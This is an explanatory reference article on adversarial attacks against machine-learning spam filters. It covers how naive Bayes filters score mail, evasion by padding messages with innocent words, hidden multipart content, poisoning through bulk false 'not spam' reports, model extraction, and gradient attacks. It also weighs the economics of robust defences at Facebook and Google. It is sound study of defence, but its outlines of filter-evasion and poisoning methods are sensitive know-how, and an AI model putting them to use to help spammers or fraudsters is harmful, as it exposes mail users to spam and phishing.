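# Adversarial attacks on spam filters: what research shows and what attackers do

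## How spam filters learn and how they can be misled

A spam filter is a program that decides whether an incoming email goes to the inbox, goes to a junk folder or is not delivered at all. Most filters now rely on machine learning. They learn to recognize spam from large collections of mail that people have already sorted into spam and ham, the usual word for legitimate mail.

Spammers and fraudsters can exploit this dependence on data in two ways. They can word a message so that the filter's statistical analysis misclassifies it, or they can tamper with the examples the filter learns from. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks on any system that learns from data, and of defences against them. Much of the field's early work concerned spam, and the attacks are still easiest to understand in the simplest learned filters.

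### From word counts to a score

Programmers who try to block spam usually begin with hand-written rules. Paul Graham, a programmer and essayist, spent about six months on them before he tried statistics, and he explained why he switched in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives (legitimate messages wrongly marked as spam). But when he made his rules stricter to catch the last few percent of spam, they also caught more legitimate mail.

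Graham counted words instead of writing rules. He took about 4,000 spams and 4,000 legitimate messages, including their headers and formatting code, split them into words and word-like fragments, and recorded how often each appeared in either group. This revealed signs of spam that no one writing rules would have thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text, which was as good an indicator as any pornographic term. Graham acknowledged in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that two research groups had presented papers on the idea at a conference in 1998. The more effective of their filters caught only 92% of spam, with 1.16% false positives. Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and, on his own mail, blocked nothing legitimate.

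Bayes' rule turns the counts into a score. Suppose, to use an example of Graham's, that "cash" appears in 200 of 1,000 spams and in 3 of 500 legitimate messages. The rates are 20% and 0.6%, so the word is about 33 times as common in spam. That number is the word's likelihood ratio, P(word|spam)/P(word|ham): the probability of meeting the word in a spam message, divided by the probability of meeting it in ham. A naive Bayes filter multiplies the ratios of the words it finds:

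odds of spam = P(spam)/P(ham) × P(word₁|spam)/P(word₁|ham) × P(word₂|spam)/P(word₂|ham) × …

The first factor is the odds that a message is spam before the filter has looked at any words. The method is called "naive" because it treats every word as separate evidence. Words such as "unsubscribe" and "opt-in" tend to appear together, so the filter counts overlapping evidence twice. This often makes its probabilities too extreme, but it can still sort mail well.

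If spam and ham are equally common, a message with two telling words whose spam-to-ham ratios are 20 and 5 has odds of 20 × 5, or 100 to 1, of being spam. Suppose the sender then adds four words that are each four times as common in ham as in spam, giving each a ratio of 1/4. Together they multiply the odds by 1/256, which lowers them to 100/256, or about 0.39 to 1.

| Added words with ratio 1/4 | Odds of spam | Probability of spam |
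|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 25 to 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 6.25 to 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 1.56 to 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.39 to 1 | 28% |

The two words that suggest spam are still in the message, and their ratios have not changed. The filter is working as designed when it combines them with the new evidence.

A spammer may struggle to find four such words. Graham's filter considers only the fifteen words furthest from neutral, so padding a message with words that are equally common in spam and ham achieves little. The spammer needs especially innocent words, and these differ from person to person. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, was common in Graham's mail and absent from his spam, which made it a kind of password for reaching him. One spam got through because it happened to contain "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and "morris", a friend's surname. Those words would have been neutral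 for most other people, and the message would probably have gone to junk.

### Why blocking wanted mail is costly

Blocking a legitimate message, called a false positive, is a much worse mistake than letting spam through. Missed spam wastes a second or so of the reader's time, but a false positive may make the reader miss a job offer or leave an invoice unpaid, and the reader may never learn of the mistake. At the 1998 filter's false positive rate of 1.16%, someone who receives 50 legitimate messages a day would lose about four a week.

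Graham considered losing a legitimate message an order of magnitude worse than receiving a spam. If that means ten times worse, a filter should block a message only when the odds of spam are better than 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. He used a cutoff of 90%, but thought the exact figure mattered little because few messages scored near the middle. He also doubled the count of every word in his legitimate mail to bias the scores further towards letting messages through.

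This caution helps the spammer. In the example above, it would take four added words to get past a filter that blocked everything more likely to be spam than not, but only two to get past one with a 90% cutoff. The spammer only has to bring the message's spam probability below the cutoff, even if the message is still more likely to be spam than not.

False positives are also hard to correct. Graham observed that the better a filter becomes, the less carefully people check what it has caught. Bradley Taylor, Dan Fingal and Douglas Aberdeen of Google found the same problem at a much larger scale. *The War Against Spam*, their short paper from around 2007, reported that many users hardly ever open the spam folder to report a mistake. Filters therefore get the least retraining data about false positives, which are their most harmful errors.

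### Filters in use today

By the time of that paper, Google's mail service used much more than word counts. Taylor and colleagues describe hand-written rules, rules that a learning system inferred from data, the grouping of similar messages, and a reputation score for each sender. The reputation system keeps a running count of spam and non-spam from each internet address and domain, based on automatic classification and on reports from users who press "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Mail from a source with a very low reputation goes straight to spam, whatever its wording.

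Google has since added to these layers. Elie Bursztein, who then worked on the company's defences against abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that Gmail's filter used a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a neural network and some techniques he preferred to keep secret. A linear classifier gives each feature of a message a fixed number of points and adds them up. Naive Bayes is a simple linear classifier, because taking logarithms turns its multiplication of ratios into addition. A neural network passes the features through several layers of calculation, so the effect of one word can depend on all the others. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists the sender's address and domain, authentication (proof that the mail comes from the domain it displays) and user reports among the signals.

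More recent additions deal with the text itself. TechSpot's *Gmail wants to win the war on junk mail* describes RETVec, a Google model that compares characters by shape, so it still recognises a word spelled with look-alike symbols. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) describes a large language model that Google trained on phishing, malware and spam, and reports that it blocks 20% more spam than before. Another model supervises the existing defences and weighs hundreds of signals when one of those defences flags a risky message.

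A layered system is one such defence, in which a learned model is one of several checks that an attacker must pass. Google said in both 2022 and 2024 that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Neither announcement gives a false positive rate, and without one it is hard to judge how good the filter is, because a program that blocked every email would also block 100% of spam.

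### Four kinds of attack

Evasion means changing a message so that an already trained filter misjudges it. The four added words are a theoretical example. Bursztein describes a real one, in which a spammer noticed that when an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last. The spammer filled an invisible first part with the names of many reputable domains, which the filter also counted, while the reader saw the sales pitch.

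Poisoning works earlier, on the data or labels from which the filter learns. In the earlier example, the word "cash" had a spam probability of 97%. If a spammer with many email accounts could have 100 messages containing the word filed as legitimate, 103 of the 600 legitimate messages would contain it, and the probability would drop to about 54%. The filter would then give the word almost no weight in anyone's mail. This form of poisoning, which shifts the boundary between good and bad in the attacker's favour, is called model skewing. Bursztein reports that spammer groups have tried it on Gmail by marking spam as "not spam" in bulk. Attackers can also use poisoning to cause false positives. NIST (2025), the US standards agency's catalogue of attacks, cites work from 2008 in which Nelson and colleagues sent a filter spam stuffed with long runs of ordinary words. Once the filter had learned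 those words as signs of spam, it began to block legitimate mail, and people switch off a filter that does this often enough.

Feedback abuse means using the reporting buttons to harm someone else. A shop owner might pay for a few thousand "Report Spam" clicks on a competitor's newsletter, hoping to lower the competitor's reputation score and send its mail to junk. Bursztein classes this as a type of poisoning, which is reasonable because the false reports may end up as training data. Unlike model skewing, which harms the provider and its users by letting through more spam, feedback abuse harms a legitimate sender by cutting it off from its readers.

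Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its outputs. A spammer could send thousands of varied messages to his own accounts, note which ones reach the inbox, and train a private filter on the results. He could then test new wordings on the copy as often as he liked without the provider seeing the tests. Researchers have done something close to this with the email protection of the security company Proofpoint. According to NIST, they trained a shadow model and used what they learned from it against the real system.

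### What the attacker knows

How hard it is to mislead a filter depends on what the attacker can see. In a white-box setting, the attacker knows the whole model, including its training data, structure and parameters. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the results. Grey-box settings fall between the two. For instance, the attacker might know which features the filter uses but not how much weight each carries.

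Few spammers could get white-box access to a large provider's filter. Researchers study this setting because a model that withstands an attacker who knows everything should also withstand one who knows less. In *Wild Patterns* (2018), a history of the field, Biggio and Roli also caution against taking "black-box" too literally. An attacker who knows no details of a particular filter still knows that it sorts mail, and can guess that it looks at words, links and sender addresses. He needs some such idea to know what to change.

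Black-box attacks need feedback, which is hard to get from a mail filter. In research, a typical black-box attack sends a model a series of altered inputs and records either a score or only a verdict for each. According to NIST, recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. Against a mail filter, every query is an email, and the verdict appears only in the recipient's account. Spammers get around this by opening their own accounts. Taylor and colleagues assumed that spammers regularly test whether their messages arrive, so they advised against sorting the junk folder by spam score or including scores in message headers. Users would have liked both features, but either would have shown spammers how close a message came to getting through.

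### Gradients and adversarial examples

The most powerful attacks in the research literature use gradients. A gradient lists, for each feature of the input, the rate at which the model's score changes when that feature changes slightly. A linear filter's gradient is its table of points, which is the same for every message. An attacker who has the table removes or disguises the words with the most points for spam, adds those with the most points for ham, and stops when the total falls below the cutoff.

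Neural networks and other nonlinear models have no such fixed table, and for some years researchers hoped that this would protect them. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, who built a detector for malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of samples. They suspected that the model's nonlinearity was the reason. Biggio and his co-workers thought the attack failed because it was suited to linear models. They calculated the gradient at the sample, changed the sample slightly in the direction that lowered its score fastest, and repeated this until the model judged it harmless or they reached the limit on changes. This worked on nonlinear models, even when the attackers lacked the target model and calculated the gradients on a substitute trained on similar data, because inputs that fool one model often fool another.

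An adversarial example is an input that has been altered, by such an attack or any other method, so that a model gets it wrong. Many papers add that the change should be too small for a person to notice. Biggio and Roli regard this as a misconception, and for spam they are surely right, because a spammer has no reason to minimize changes as long as the reader can still follow the pitch and click the link.

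Gradient-based attacks are harder to apply to text than to images. An attacker can raise a pixel's brightness by a fraction of one percent but cannot add a fraction of a word to an email. The attacker has to translate the gradient's direction into whole words, and the message must still make sense afterwards.

### From spam to images

One of the first attacks of this sort used one learned filter to beat another, without needing gradients. John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile filter project, presented it at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004. He recalled in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) that he added random words to a short spam, along with a remote image that reported back whenever a copy got through. A second Bayesian filter learned from those reports which words had helped. Without this feedback, random words were close to useless. After sending 10,000 messages to a single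 user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam past that user's filter. He called the result impractical, and anyone could prevent the attack by switching off remote images.

Other researchers soon formalized the problem. Biggio and Roli credit Dalvi and colleagues, in 2004, and then Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek with showing that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past linear filters while keeping the message readable. Training attacks followed within a few years. Researchers introduced the gradient attack on nonlinear models in 2013, still with spam and malware in mind.

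Christian Szegedy and colleagues arrived at nearly the same technique around the same time, while studying what neural networks for image recognition had learned. They looked for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel a picture. They had expected objects or backgrounds to be visibly altered, but people could barely see the changes they found. This caught the attention of a much larger research community, and images became the field's main subject. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the 88 papers on attacks and defences at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found that 89% tested only neural networks and 63% dealt with computer vision.

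Researchers have since written thousands of papers on adversarial examples. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, kept a public list of them, which had reached 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda's automatic continuation of the list had found another 2,806 by 1 September 2026, though its classifier will have wrongly included some papers.

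Recorded incidents are few by comparison and seldom resemble the attacks in the papers. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include researchers at Meta and Norton, found that the attackers in the known cases mostly guessed or followed a rough rule of thumb. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats their observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever having used gradients to escape detection. It offers no new search for such evidence, so it is weaker confirmation than its later date suggests. Bursztein describes attackers who constantly probe classifiers and a black market that sells them help, but the methods common in the research literature are almost entirely missing from accounts of what these attackers do.

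## The view that attackers have cheaper ways in

One explanation for the gap between research and practice is that spammers and fraudsters work for money, so they use the cheapest method that gets enough messages through, which is rarely calculating gradients. The companies that defend against them also have limited budgets, which they spend on stopping the attacks they are most likely to face. Apruzzese and colleagues made this case in 2022. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) analyzes when a company should pay for a model that resists adversarial attacks.

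### Attacks have to pay

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argued that trying to protect against every possible attack makes sense in high-security settings but not against criminals who target two billion internet users for profit. Security engineers traditionally take this approach because they assume that an attacker will find a system's weakest point. But these criminals have finite gains, their attacks cost something, and they must profit on average. They therefore need methods whose cost hardly grows with the number of targets, or an efficient way to find the few targets worth attacking.

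*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, gives an example of an attack that works on some individuals but would lose money at scale. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Spam depends on volume even more. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a single spam post has very little expected value, because most people who see an ad for fake Ray-Bans don't buy them. Suppose one recipient in a million buys a pair and the spammer earns $20. Each message is then worth 0.002 cents, too little to justify ten minutes of work on it even if it is certain to arrive. A trick reused in 50 million messages is worth up to $1,000.

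Facebook's engineers were using this reasoning against spammers in 2015. Jonathan Gross, an engineering manager there, said that attackers abandon campaigns that don't pay, according to Facebook's summary of a conference it held that year. The company had raised spammers' costs by making developer accounts scarce and demanding more verification, and had reduced their income by detecting spam sooner. Gross said that product changes often work better than a spam classifier. Such changes make fooling the classifier less profitable, even if doing so is just as easy.

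### The expensive part of an attack

Calculating gradients takes little effort for someone who has a suitable model. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, thinks most of the effort goes into engineering a tool that can produce "a diverse set of attacks with no obvious watermarks". He said this in a Twitter discussion in July 2022, which Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. His colleague Joshua Saxe had written that adversarial examples were not a first priority for their team. Battista Biggio, the co-author of *Wild Patterns*, replied that an automated search might still find blind spots in a complex system. Berlin asked why Sophos should give priority to this threat when many more common attacks already got past detectors.

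A watermark in this sense is any trait that the tool leaves in everything it makes, such as the same odd block of padding. An optimization program may get one malicious file past a detector, but a criminal business needs thousands of files. If they all share a trait, an analyst can write one rule that blocks the whole batch without retraining the learned model. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale, and that the attacker would then have to rewrite the program that generated the files.

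Biggio answered that it depended on the attack, since some changes, such as adding a section to a program file, are legitimate. He also said that he and his colleagues had wanted to show that detectors that learn from a file's raw bytes are especially insecure, and had never tried to beat a full commercial product. Apruzzese and colleagues think both men had a point and were talking about different attackers. Berlin had mass campaigns in mind, while the attackers in research papers tend to be subtle.

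His argument is therefore weakest for targeted fraud. An attacker who sends one forged invoice to one finance department leaves no batch for an analyst to examine. Berlin was also making an untested prediction about his own company's product, and he was discussing malware rather than spam. Varied emails should be easier to produce than varied programs, because a spam email only has to remain readable, while a malicious program has to keep working after the attacker alters it.

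Attackers can also optimize systematically against a model without computing gradients, so the lack of gradients in known attacks does not rule this out. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, then tries many changes and keeps the best. An attacker could run the same procedure with randomly chosen changes, although he would probably need more attempts.

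The economic argument depends on the cost of the whole attack, including the attacker's time. Researchers seldom measure this total. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 27% did not mention costs, and the others most often measured cost by the number of queries, which leaves out human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed an evasion contest in which the team that used the fewest queries was the last to finish.

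### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe how Facebook stops spam. They imagine a spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with text that lures people to a link. A standard black-box attack would require unlimited queries, a single classifier that looks only at content, and a verdict the spammer can see immediately. Facebook's system instead has four layers, which the authors call automation, access, activity and application.

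The automation layer looks for bots and scripts that read pages or post, whether or not they are logged in. A black-box attack sends many requests in a short time, which this layer is built to block. The spammer could slow down or post by hand, but each query would then take longer.

The access layer checks whether the poster gained access legitimately. Most abuse comes from fake or hijacked accounts, and some comes from fake advertisers or stolen access tokens, the digital keys that let software act on a user's behalf. An attacker's queries therefore use up accounts. If Facebook closed an account after 20 suspicious posts, 1,000 queries would use up 50 accounts.

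The activity layer examines an account's behaviour, including whom it interacts with, what mix of actions it takes and how fast it acts. The assumption that a spammer faces only a content classifier is wrong here, because changing an image doesn't alter how fast the account posts. A spammer who needs volume can't easily behave like an ordinary user. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that a patient spammer who posts rarely and imitates real people would be harder to detect. They accept this weakness because such an attack takes a lot of effort and each post earns very little.

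Only the application layer judges the content itself, for example with deep-learning models that detect nudity or hate speech. Researchers typically attack these models in their papers. In a February 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues noted that few events reach this layer. If the earlier layers work well, most events that reach it are small violations by real users.

The spammer doesn't get a clear verdict either. A separate step determines whether to ban the user, remove the post, demand a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from bots) or wait. Someone whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it, and the same post may get a different response the next time. The layers also share their results, so an account that looks slightly fake may get a lower posting limit. When the response changes, the spammer can't be sure that his latest change to the image caused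 it.

This description of a design includes no figures on how much spam each layer stops, and the authors warn that a complicated system is not necessarily robust. A spammer could also avoid most of the queries by preparing his image on a substitute model and posting only the finished version, although he would still need accounts and have to post in volume.

Email is also more open than Facebook. Anyone can write to a Gmail address without a Google account, so the provider has to rely on authentication and sender reputation in place of an access layer. Spammers can also test messages on their own accounts. The economic argument is therefore weaker for spam than for network intrusion. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) consider query-based attacks impractical because outsiders can't see an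 intrusion detector's decisions. They also found that continuous retraining can weaken gradient-based attacks, even when the new training data contains no adversarial examples. That finding should carry over to spam filters better than the argument about queries, because spam filters need frequent retraining anyway.

### How defenders choose what to spend on

Apruzzese and colleagues want defenders to weigh costs against benefits, as attackers do. A defender should first estimate how likely an attack is from what it would cost the attacker and what he would gain. The defender should then combine that likelihood with the potential damage to assess the risk, and build a countermeasure only if the risk justifies its cost. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* applies this reasoning to network intrusion and concludes that most defences against gradient-based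 attacks are expensive and bring little return.

Many companies give these attacks a low priority. In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. But Apruzzese and colleagues report that when researchers asked hundreds of practitioners in 2022 about defending against such attacks, the general response was "Why do so?" Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. These responses are weak evidence that the risk is low, because some developers in these surveys admitted that they had never thought about securing their models, so they can't have weighed whether it was worthwhile.

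Even a careful calculation of whether a defence is worth the money may leave out the victims' losses. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets past a company's malware detector and demands a ransom from the customer who bought it. If the customer pays, the attacker gains what the customer loses. The vendor usually loses very little because its contract protects it, and it may earn money by helping with the recovery. Mail providers are in a similar position when a user falls for a phishing email, because the user bears most of the loss. A defence can therefore not be worth the money to the provider, even if it would be worth it to the provider and its users together.

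### When a robust model pays

Raff and colleagues expressed the defender's decision as an equation. They call a model robust if an outsider cannot easily subvert it. Training such a model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and the model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs because it ignores weak clues that are useful but easy to fake. In a spam filter, innocent words are such clues. A filter that ignored them would be immune to padding, but would also lose good evidence that a message is legitimate.

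Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of all inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The left side is the expected cost of the normal model, which makes its usual errors on ordinary inputs and fails on every attack. The right side is the cost of the robust model, which has the same error rate, 1 − A + z, on ordinary inputs and attacks. Collecting the terms gives

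cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z

Now the left side is what the company saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses through extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z = pA, and the robust model is worth using whenever it gives up less than pA. Raff and colleagues reach the same result, although their printed simplified equation, pcₐz + cₙ = p(cₐA + cₙz), lacks a factor z after the first cₙ. With equally harmful errors, the printed version would mean that pA = 1, which is possible only if every input is an attack and the model is perfect. Their 2023 preprint has the same mistake.

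In their example, the normal model is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs, and 1% of inputs are attacks. Out of 10,000 inputs, it gets 9,405 of the 9,900 ordinary ones right and all 100 attacks wrong. To match that total, a robust model needs an overall accuracy of at least 94.05%, so it can lose at most 0.95 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on p, the share of inputs that are attacks. By this reference's calculation, if p were 20%, the normal model would get 7,600 of 10,000 inputs right, so a robust model would break even at 76% accuracy, a loss of 19 points.

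These figures depend on several assumptions. Raff and colleagues deliberately take the worst case, in which every attack on the normal model succeeds. They also cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. If a share s of attacks succeeds against the normal model and all errors are weighted equally, the same reasoning gives a break-even loss of p(A + s − 1). At 33%, the acceptable loss in their example falls from 0.95 points to 0.28. Raff and colleagues also write that they assume all attacks on the robust model fail, but their equation lets attacks succeed at the model's ordinary error rate. This makes little difference when attacks are rare. With 1% attacks, the acceptable loss for an immune model would be 1.01 points instead of 0.95.

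Training costs make the robust model less attractive, especially for small companies. Suppose a standard filter costs $10,000 to train and a robust version costs $1 million. If the robust version loses half a point of accuracy, 1% of inputs are attacks, and every error costs one cent, it would prevent 4.5 errors per 1,000 messages and pay for itself after about 22 billion messages. A provider that filters a billion messages a day would reach that total in about three weeks, but a company that filters a million a day would need 60 years. Both would have to pay again whenever they retrained the model from scratch.

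Greater robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy, however. Google (2023) reported that adding RETVec, its text model that copes with look-alike characters, to Gmail's spam classifier raised the spam detection rate by 38% and cut the false positive rate by 19.4%. The model also used 83% less processing on Google's machine-learning chips. Here z was negative, so the change would have been worthwhile even without any attacks. But RETVec protects mainly against disguised spelling, so its success doesn't show that a filter could resist every kind of evasion without losing accuracy.

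### How many emails are attacks?

For a spam filter, p is difficult to estimate. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, estimated that 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025 was spam. If all of it counted as attacks, a filter with 95% accuracy could give up almost 43 percentage points of accuracy to become robust. But the equation assumes that every attack gets past the normal model, and most spam doesn't.

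It makes more sense to count only the messages that fool the filter. If Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, as Google claims, Kaspersky's estimate of spam's share of email implies that less than 0.05% of all email is spam that gets through. Even if senders designed all of those messages to evade the filter, a robust model would be worth using only if it lost less than 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. This figure is rough, because Google and Kaspersky measure different mail and Google can count only the spam it knows about. The 99.9% also describes Gmail's defences as a whole, so the learned model on its own may be fooled more often.

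A company can estimate p by checking a random sample of its model's decisions by hand, as Raff and colleagues recommend. This gives a probable upper limit on the share of attacks. If 3,000 randomly chosen messages contain no attack, for example, the company can be about 95% confident that p is below 0.1%.

Such an estimate can quickly go out of date because attackers respond to defences. A spammer who finds a reliable way past a filter will send as much as he can before the provider blocks it. Today p is low partly because other methods are easier, and it would rise if those stopped working. The break-even equation treats p as fixed, so it can't be used to estimate how many attacks a robust model would deter or a weak one would attract.

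How much harm each error does also matters. Graham considered losing a legitimate message about ten times as bad as missing a spam. If the robust model's extra errors were all false positives, cₐ would be only about a tenth of cₙ, and there would be even less reason to accept those errors. With fraud, cₐ is usually larger than cₙ. Raff and colleagues point out that someone who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, or a court may force them to, whereas a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. They think the losses could differ by orders of magnitude.

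The table applies the equation to a normal model with 95% accuracy. The 0.95-point figure comes from Raff and colleagues' example, and the other figures were calculated for this reference.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs a tenth of an ordinary error | Equal costs | Attack costs ten times an ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.005 points | 0.05 points | 0.5 points |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.95 points | 8.7 points |
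| 20% | 2.3 points | 19 points | 68 points |

The last figure would require a filter that is right only 27% of the time, which no one would use. Still, it shows how much the answer can change, and that a bank could reasonably buy a robust model that a mail provider would reject.

### Where Raff and colleagues make exceptions

Raff and colleagues recommend against robust models for most companies. To explain why, they rate nine combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge. They consider all white-box attacks impractical, because anyone who has stolen a company's model and training data probably has easier ways to do harm. For example, a criminal who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can alter the medical record instead of subtly manipulating the scan. Malware authors can use off-the-shelf packers, which scramble a file's contents, and need no machine learning.

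They rate poisoning as unrealistic or impractical, with a p of about zero. This rating doesn't fit spam filters well. They assume an attacker who tampers with data a company has already collected, and they suggest preventing this with cryptographic signatures that reveal any later change. But spam filters learn partly from their users' reports. When spammers mark their own messages as "not spam", as Bursztein says they have done on Gmail, the label is false when the company collects it, so the signature would still be valid.

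They rate only one category as realistic, evasion by attackers with little or partial knowledge, which is also the attack that spam filters face most. They write that a robust model would be an important defence there, but they would first try cheaper measures, such as hand-written rules, regular retraining that makes an attacker's work obsolete, or requiring a credit card before anyone can use the model. A mail provider can adopt the first two, but it can't ask every sender for a credit card. The ratings are their own judgement and apply to an average company that uses machine learning, whereas a company that filters spam or fraud has opponents from its first day.

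The authors make exceptions for three kinds of organization. Governments face other states, which have enormous resources and can try many methods at once. Banks and other financial institutions are under constant attack because successful attacks pay so well. Companies that supply models to others are at risk because an attacker who compromises one can reach all of its customers. These exceptions cover much of the fraud detection industry, and arguably also the security companies that sell spam filters.

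Raff and colleagues advise such organizations to find out which of their models are most at risk, make those more robust, and reduce the remaining risk by changing the processes around them. They also want other companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. They warn that if a company improves only its conventional security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

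## The view that attacks are routine and defences must anticipate worse

People who want defenders to take adversarial attacks more seriously tend to make two claims. The first is that spammers adapt to filters all the time, so anyone who runs a large filter already deals with adversarial learning as part of the job. The second is that a filter should withstand a capable attacker who knows how it works, even if no such attacker has appeared yet. Engineers at Facebook and Google have given good evidence for the first claim, but the second doesn't follow from it.

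### Facebook's adversarial cycle

By March 2011, Facebook was running 25 billion checks a day on what its users read and posted. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) explained why ordinary machine learning wasn't enough for this. People who use a search engine get better results if it learns from their behaviour, but spammers lose money when a filter learns their patterns, so they hide or change them.

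Stein and colleagues divide the resulting contest into four phases, which repeat indefinitely. The spammer has the advantage in the first two, so Facebook tried to shorten those and lengthen the last two.

| Phase | What happens | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The spammer sends freely because no one has noticed | Improved user reporting and the detection of unusual behaviour |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed but is still preparing a response | Built and deployed new models faster |
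| Defence | The response works, and the spammer hasn't yet realized | Hid the response from the spammer |
| Mutate | The spammer looks for a way around it | Relied on traits that are expensive to change |

Stein and colleagues describe a phishing campaign from several years earlier, in which phishers took over accounts and sent messages with predictable subject lines to hundreds of each victim's friends. Facebook filtered these easily, so the phishers broke up the text with punctuation and formatting code, added images and varied the channels. Facebook responded by looking at users' spam reports, the senders' internet addresses and the odd formatting. To get past the address checks, the phishers had to use botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and proxies around the world. The campaign eventually failed, but similar ones kept coming.

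Facebook therefore chose its features partly by how hard they would be for an attacker to change. A slide in *Protecting the Graph* (Stein, 2011) reads, "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!" By that standard, a filter that only counts words, as Graham's did, relies on the evidence easiest to fake.

Speed also mattered more than in most machine learning. Stein and colleagues preferred a 2% false positive rate today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when the same attack would affect 100,000. At first, each new feature required new code on thousands of machines, so they wrote a language that let them add features while the system was running. Even so, in a phishing attack that they charted hour by hour, Facebook detected the attack only in the eighth hour, after the phishers had used stolen accounts to steal more.

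An engineer on Facebook's site integrity team wrote in early 2012 that attackers often reacted promptly to new protections, "sometimes within hours". Attacks usually began on Friday nights, when few staff were at their desks.

### A market in undetectable files

Bursztein's account of Google in 2018 is similar, and by then attackers could buy help. He describes underground services that test a malicious file against all the antivirus products, and others that automatically repackage files so that no product detects them. One of these services advertised a warranty. He concludes that attackers optimize their files to keep detection rates low.

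A criminal who uses both services is in effect running a black-box attack. But antivirus software is easier to test against than a mail filter, because anyone can buy a copy and run it in private. Google, by contrast, limits how much each account and internet address can do. Bursztein says such limits, now common across the industry, helped create a black market in accounts and addresses.

Neither Bursztein nor Stein and colleagues say how many attacks there were or how many succeeded, and both describe their own employer's defences. But they were well placed to observe attacks, and they agree that attackers keep adapting. Their views are also closer to those of Apruzzese and colleagues than they might seem, because the adaptations they describe involve guesswork, trial and error, and purchased tools. Even the attempts to poison Gmail's filter consisted of false "not spam" reports. Bursztein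 discusses adversarial examples against neural networks as related research and gives no example of criminals using them.

Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as an adversarial attack. Large providers face padding and misspelling every day, but the engineers' accounts contain no mathematically computed attacks.

### Testing against an attacker who knows everything

The argument from prudence begins with the problem that defenders who only react to attacks are always one step behind, so users receive each new kind of spam before a defence against it exists. Biggio and Roli give the example of image spam, which spammers invented in 2005 to get around filters that read text. Spammers put the sales pitch in a picture, and defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, much as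 websites distort the letters in a CAPTCHA, and defenders had to develop filters that learned from the images' visual properties.

Biggio and Roli recommend going through this cycle before the system is deployed. The designer describes what a plausible attacker wants, knows and can change. The designer then simulates the attack, measures the damage and adds a defence if the damage is serious.

People who hold this view recommend measuring a filter's accuracy under attacks of increasing strength. Suppose one filter is 99% accurate on ordinary mail but 40% accurate when the spammer may change ten words, while another is 97% accurate on ordinary mail and 85% accurate under the same attack. Someone who tested only on ordinary mail would choose the first. If the test uses a white-box attacker, who knows how the filter works, it also gives an estimate of the worst case.

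The white-box assumption also reflects an old principle, that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. The principle comes from cryptography, where a system can be public as long as its key is secret, and the owner can quickly replace a stolen key. A learned filter has no part that is as easy to replace. Some researchers tried to protect neural networks by hiding their gradients, but Biggio and Roli note that attackers can get around this with a substitute model.

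Studying commercial products has also revealed ways to evade them. Raff and colleagues describe how researchers took apart the antivirus product Cylance and found a whitelist meant to prevent false positives. Adding strings from the whitelist to malicious files made Cylance accept the files. Raff and colleagues are otherwise sceptical of robust models, but they consider robust learning one of the few workable remedies here, because the company sold the product to home users and anyone could study it.

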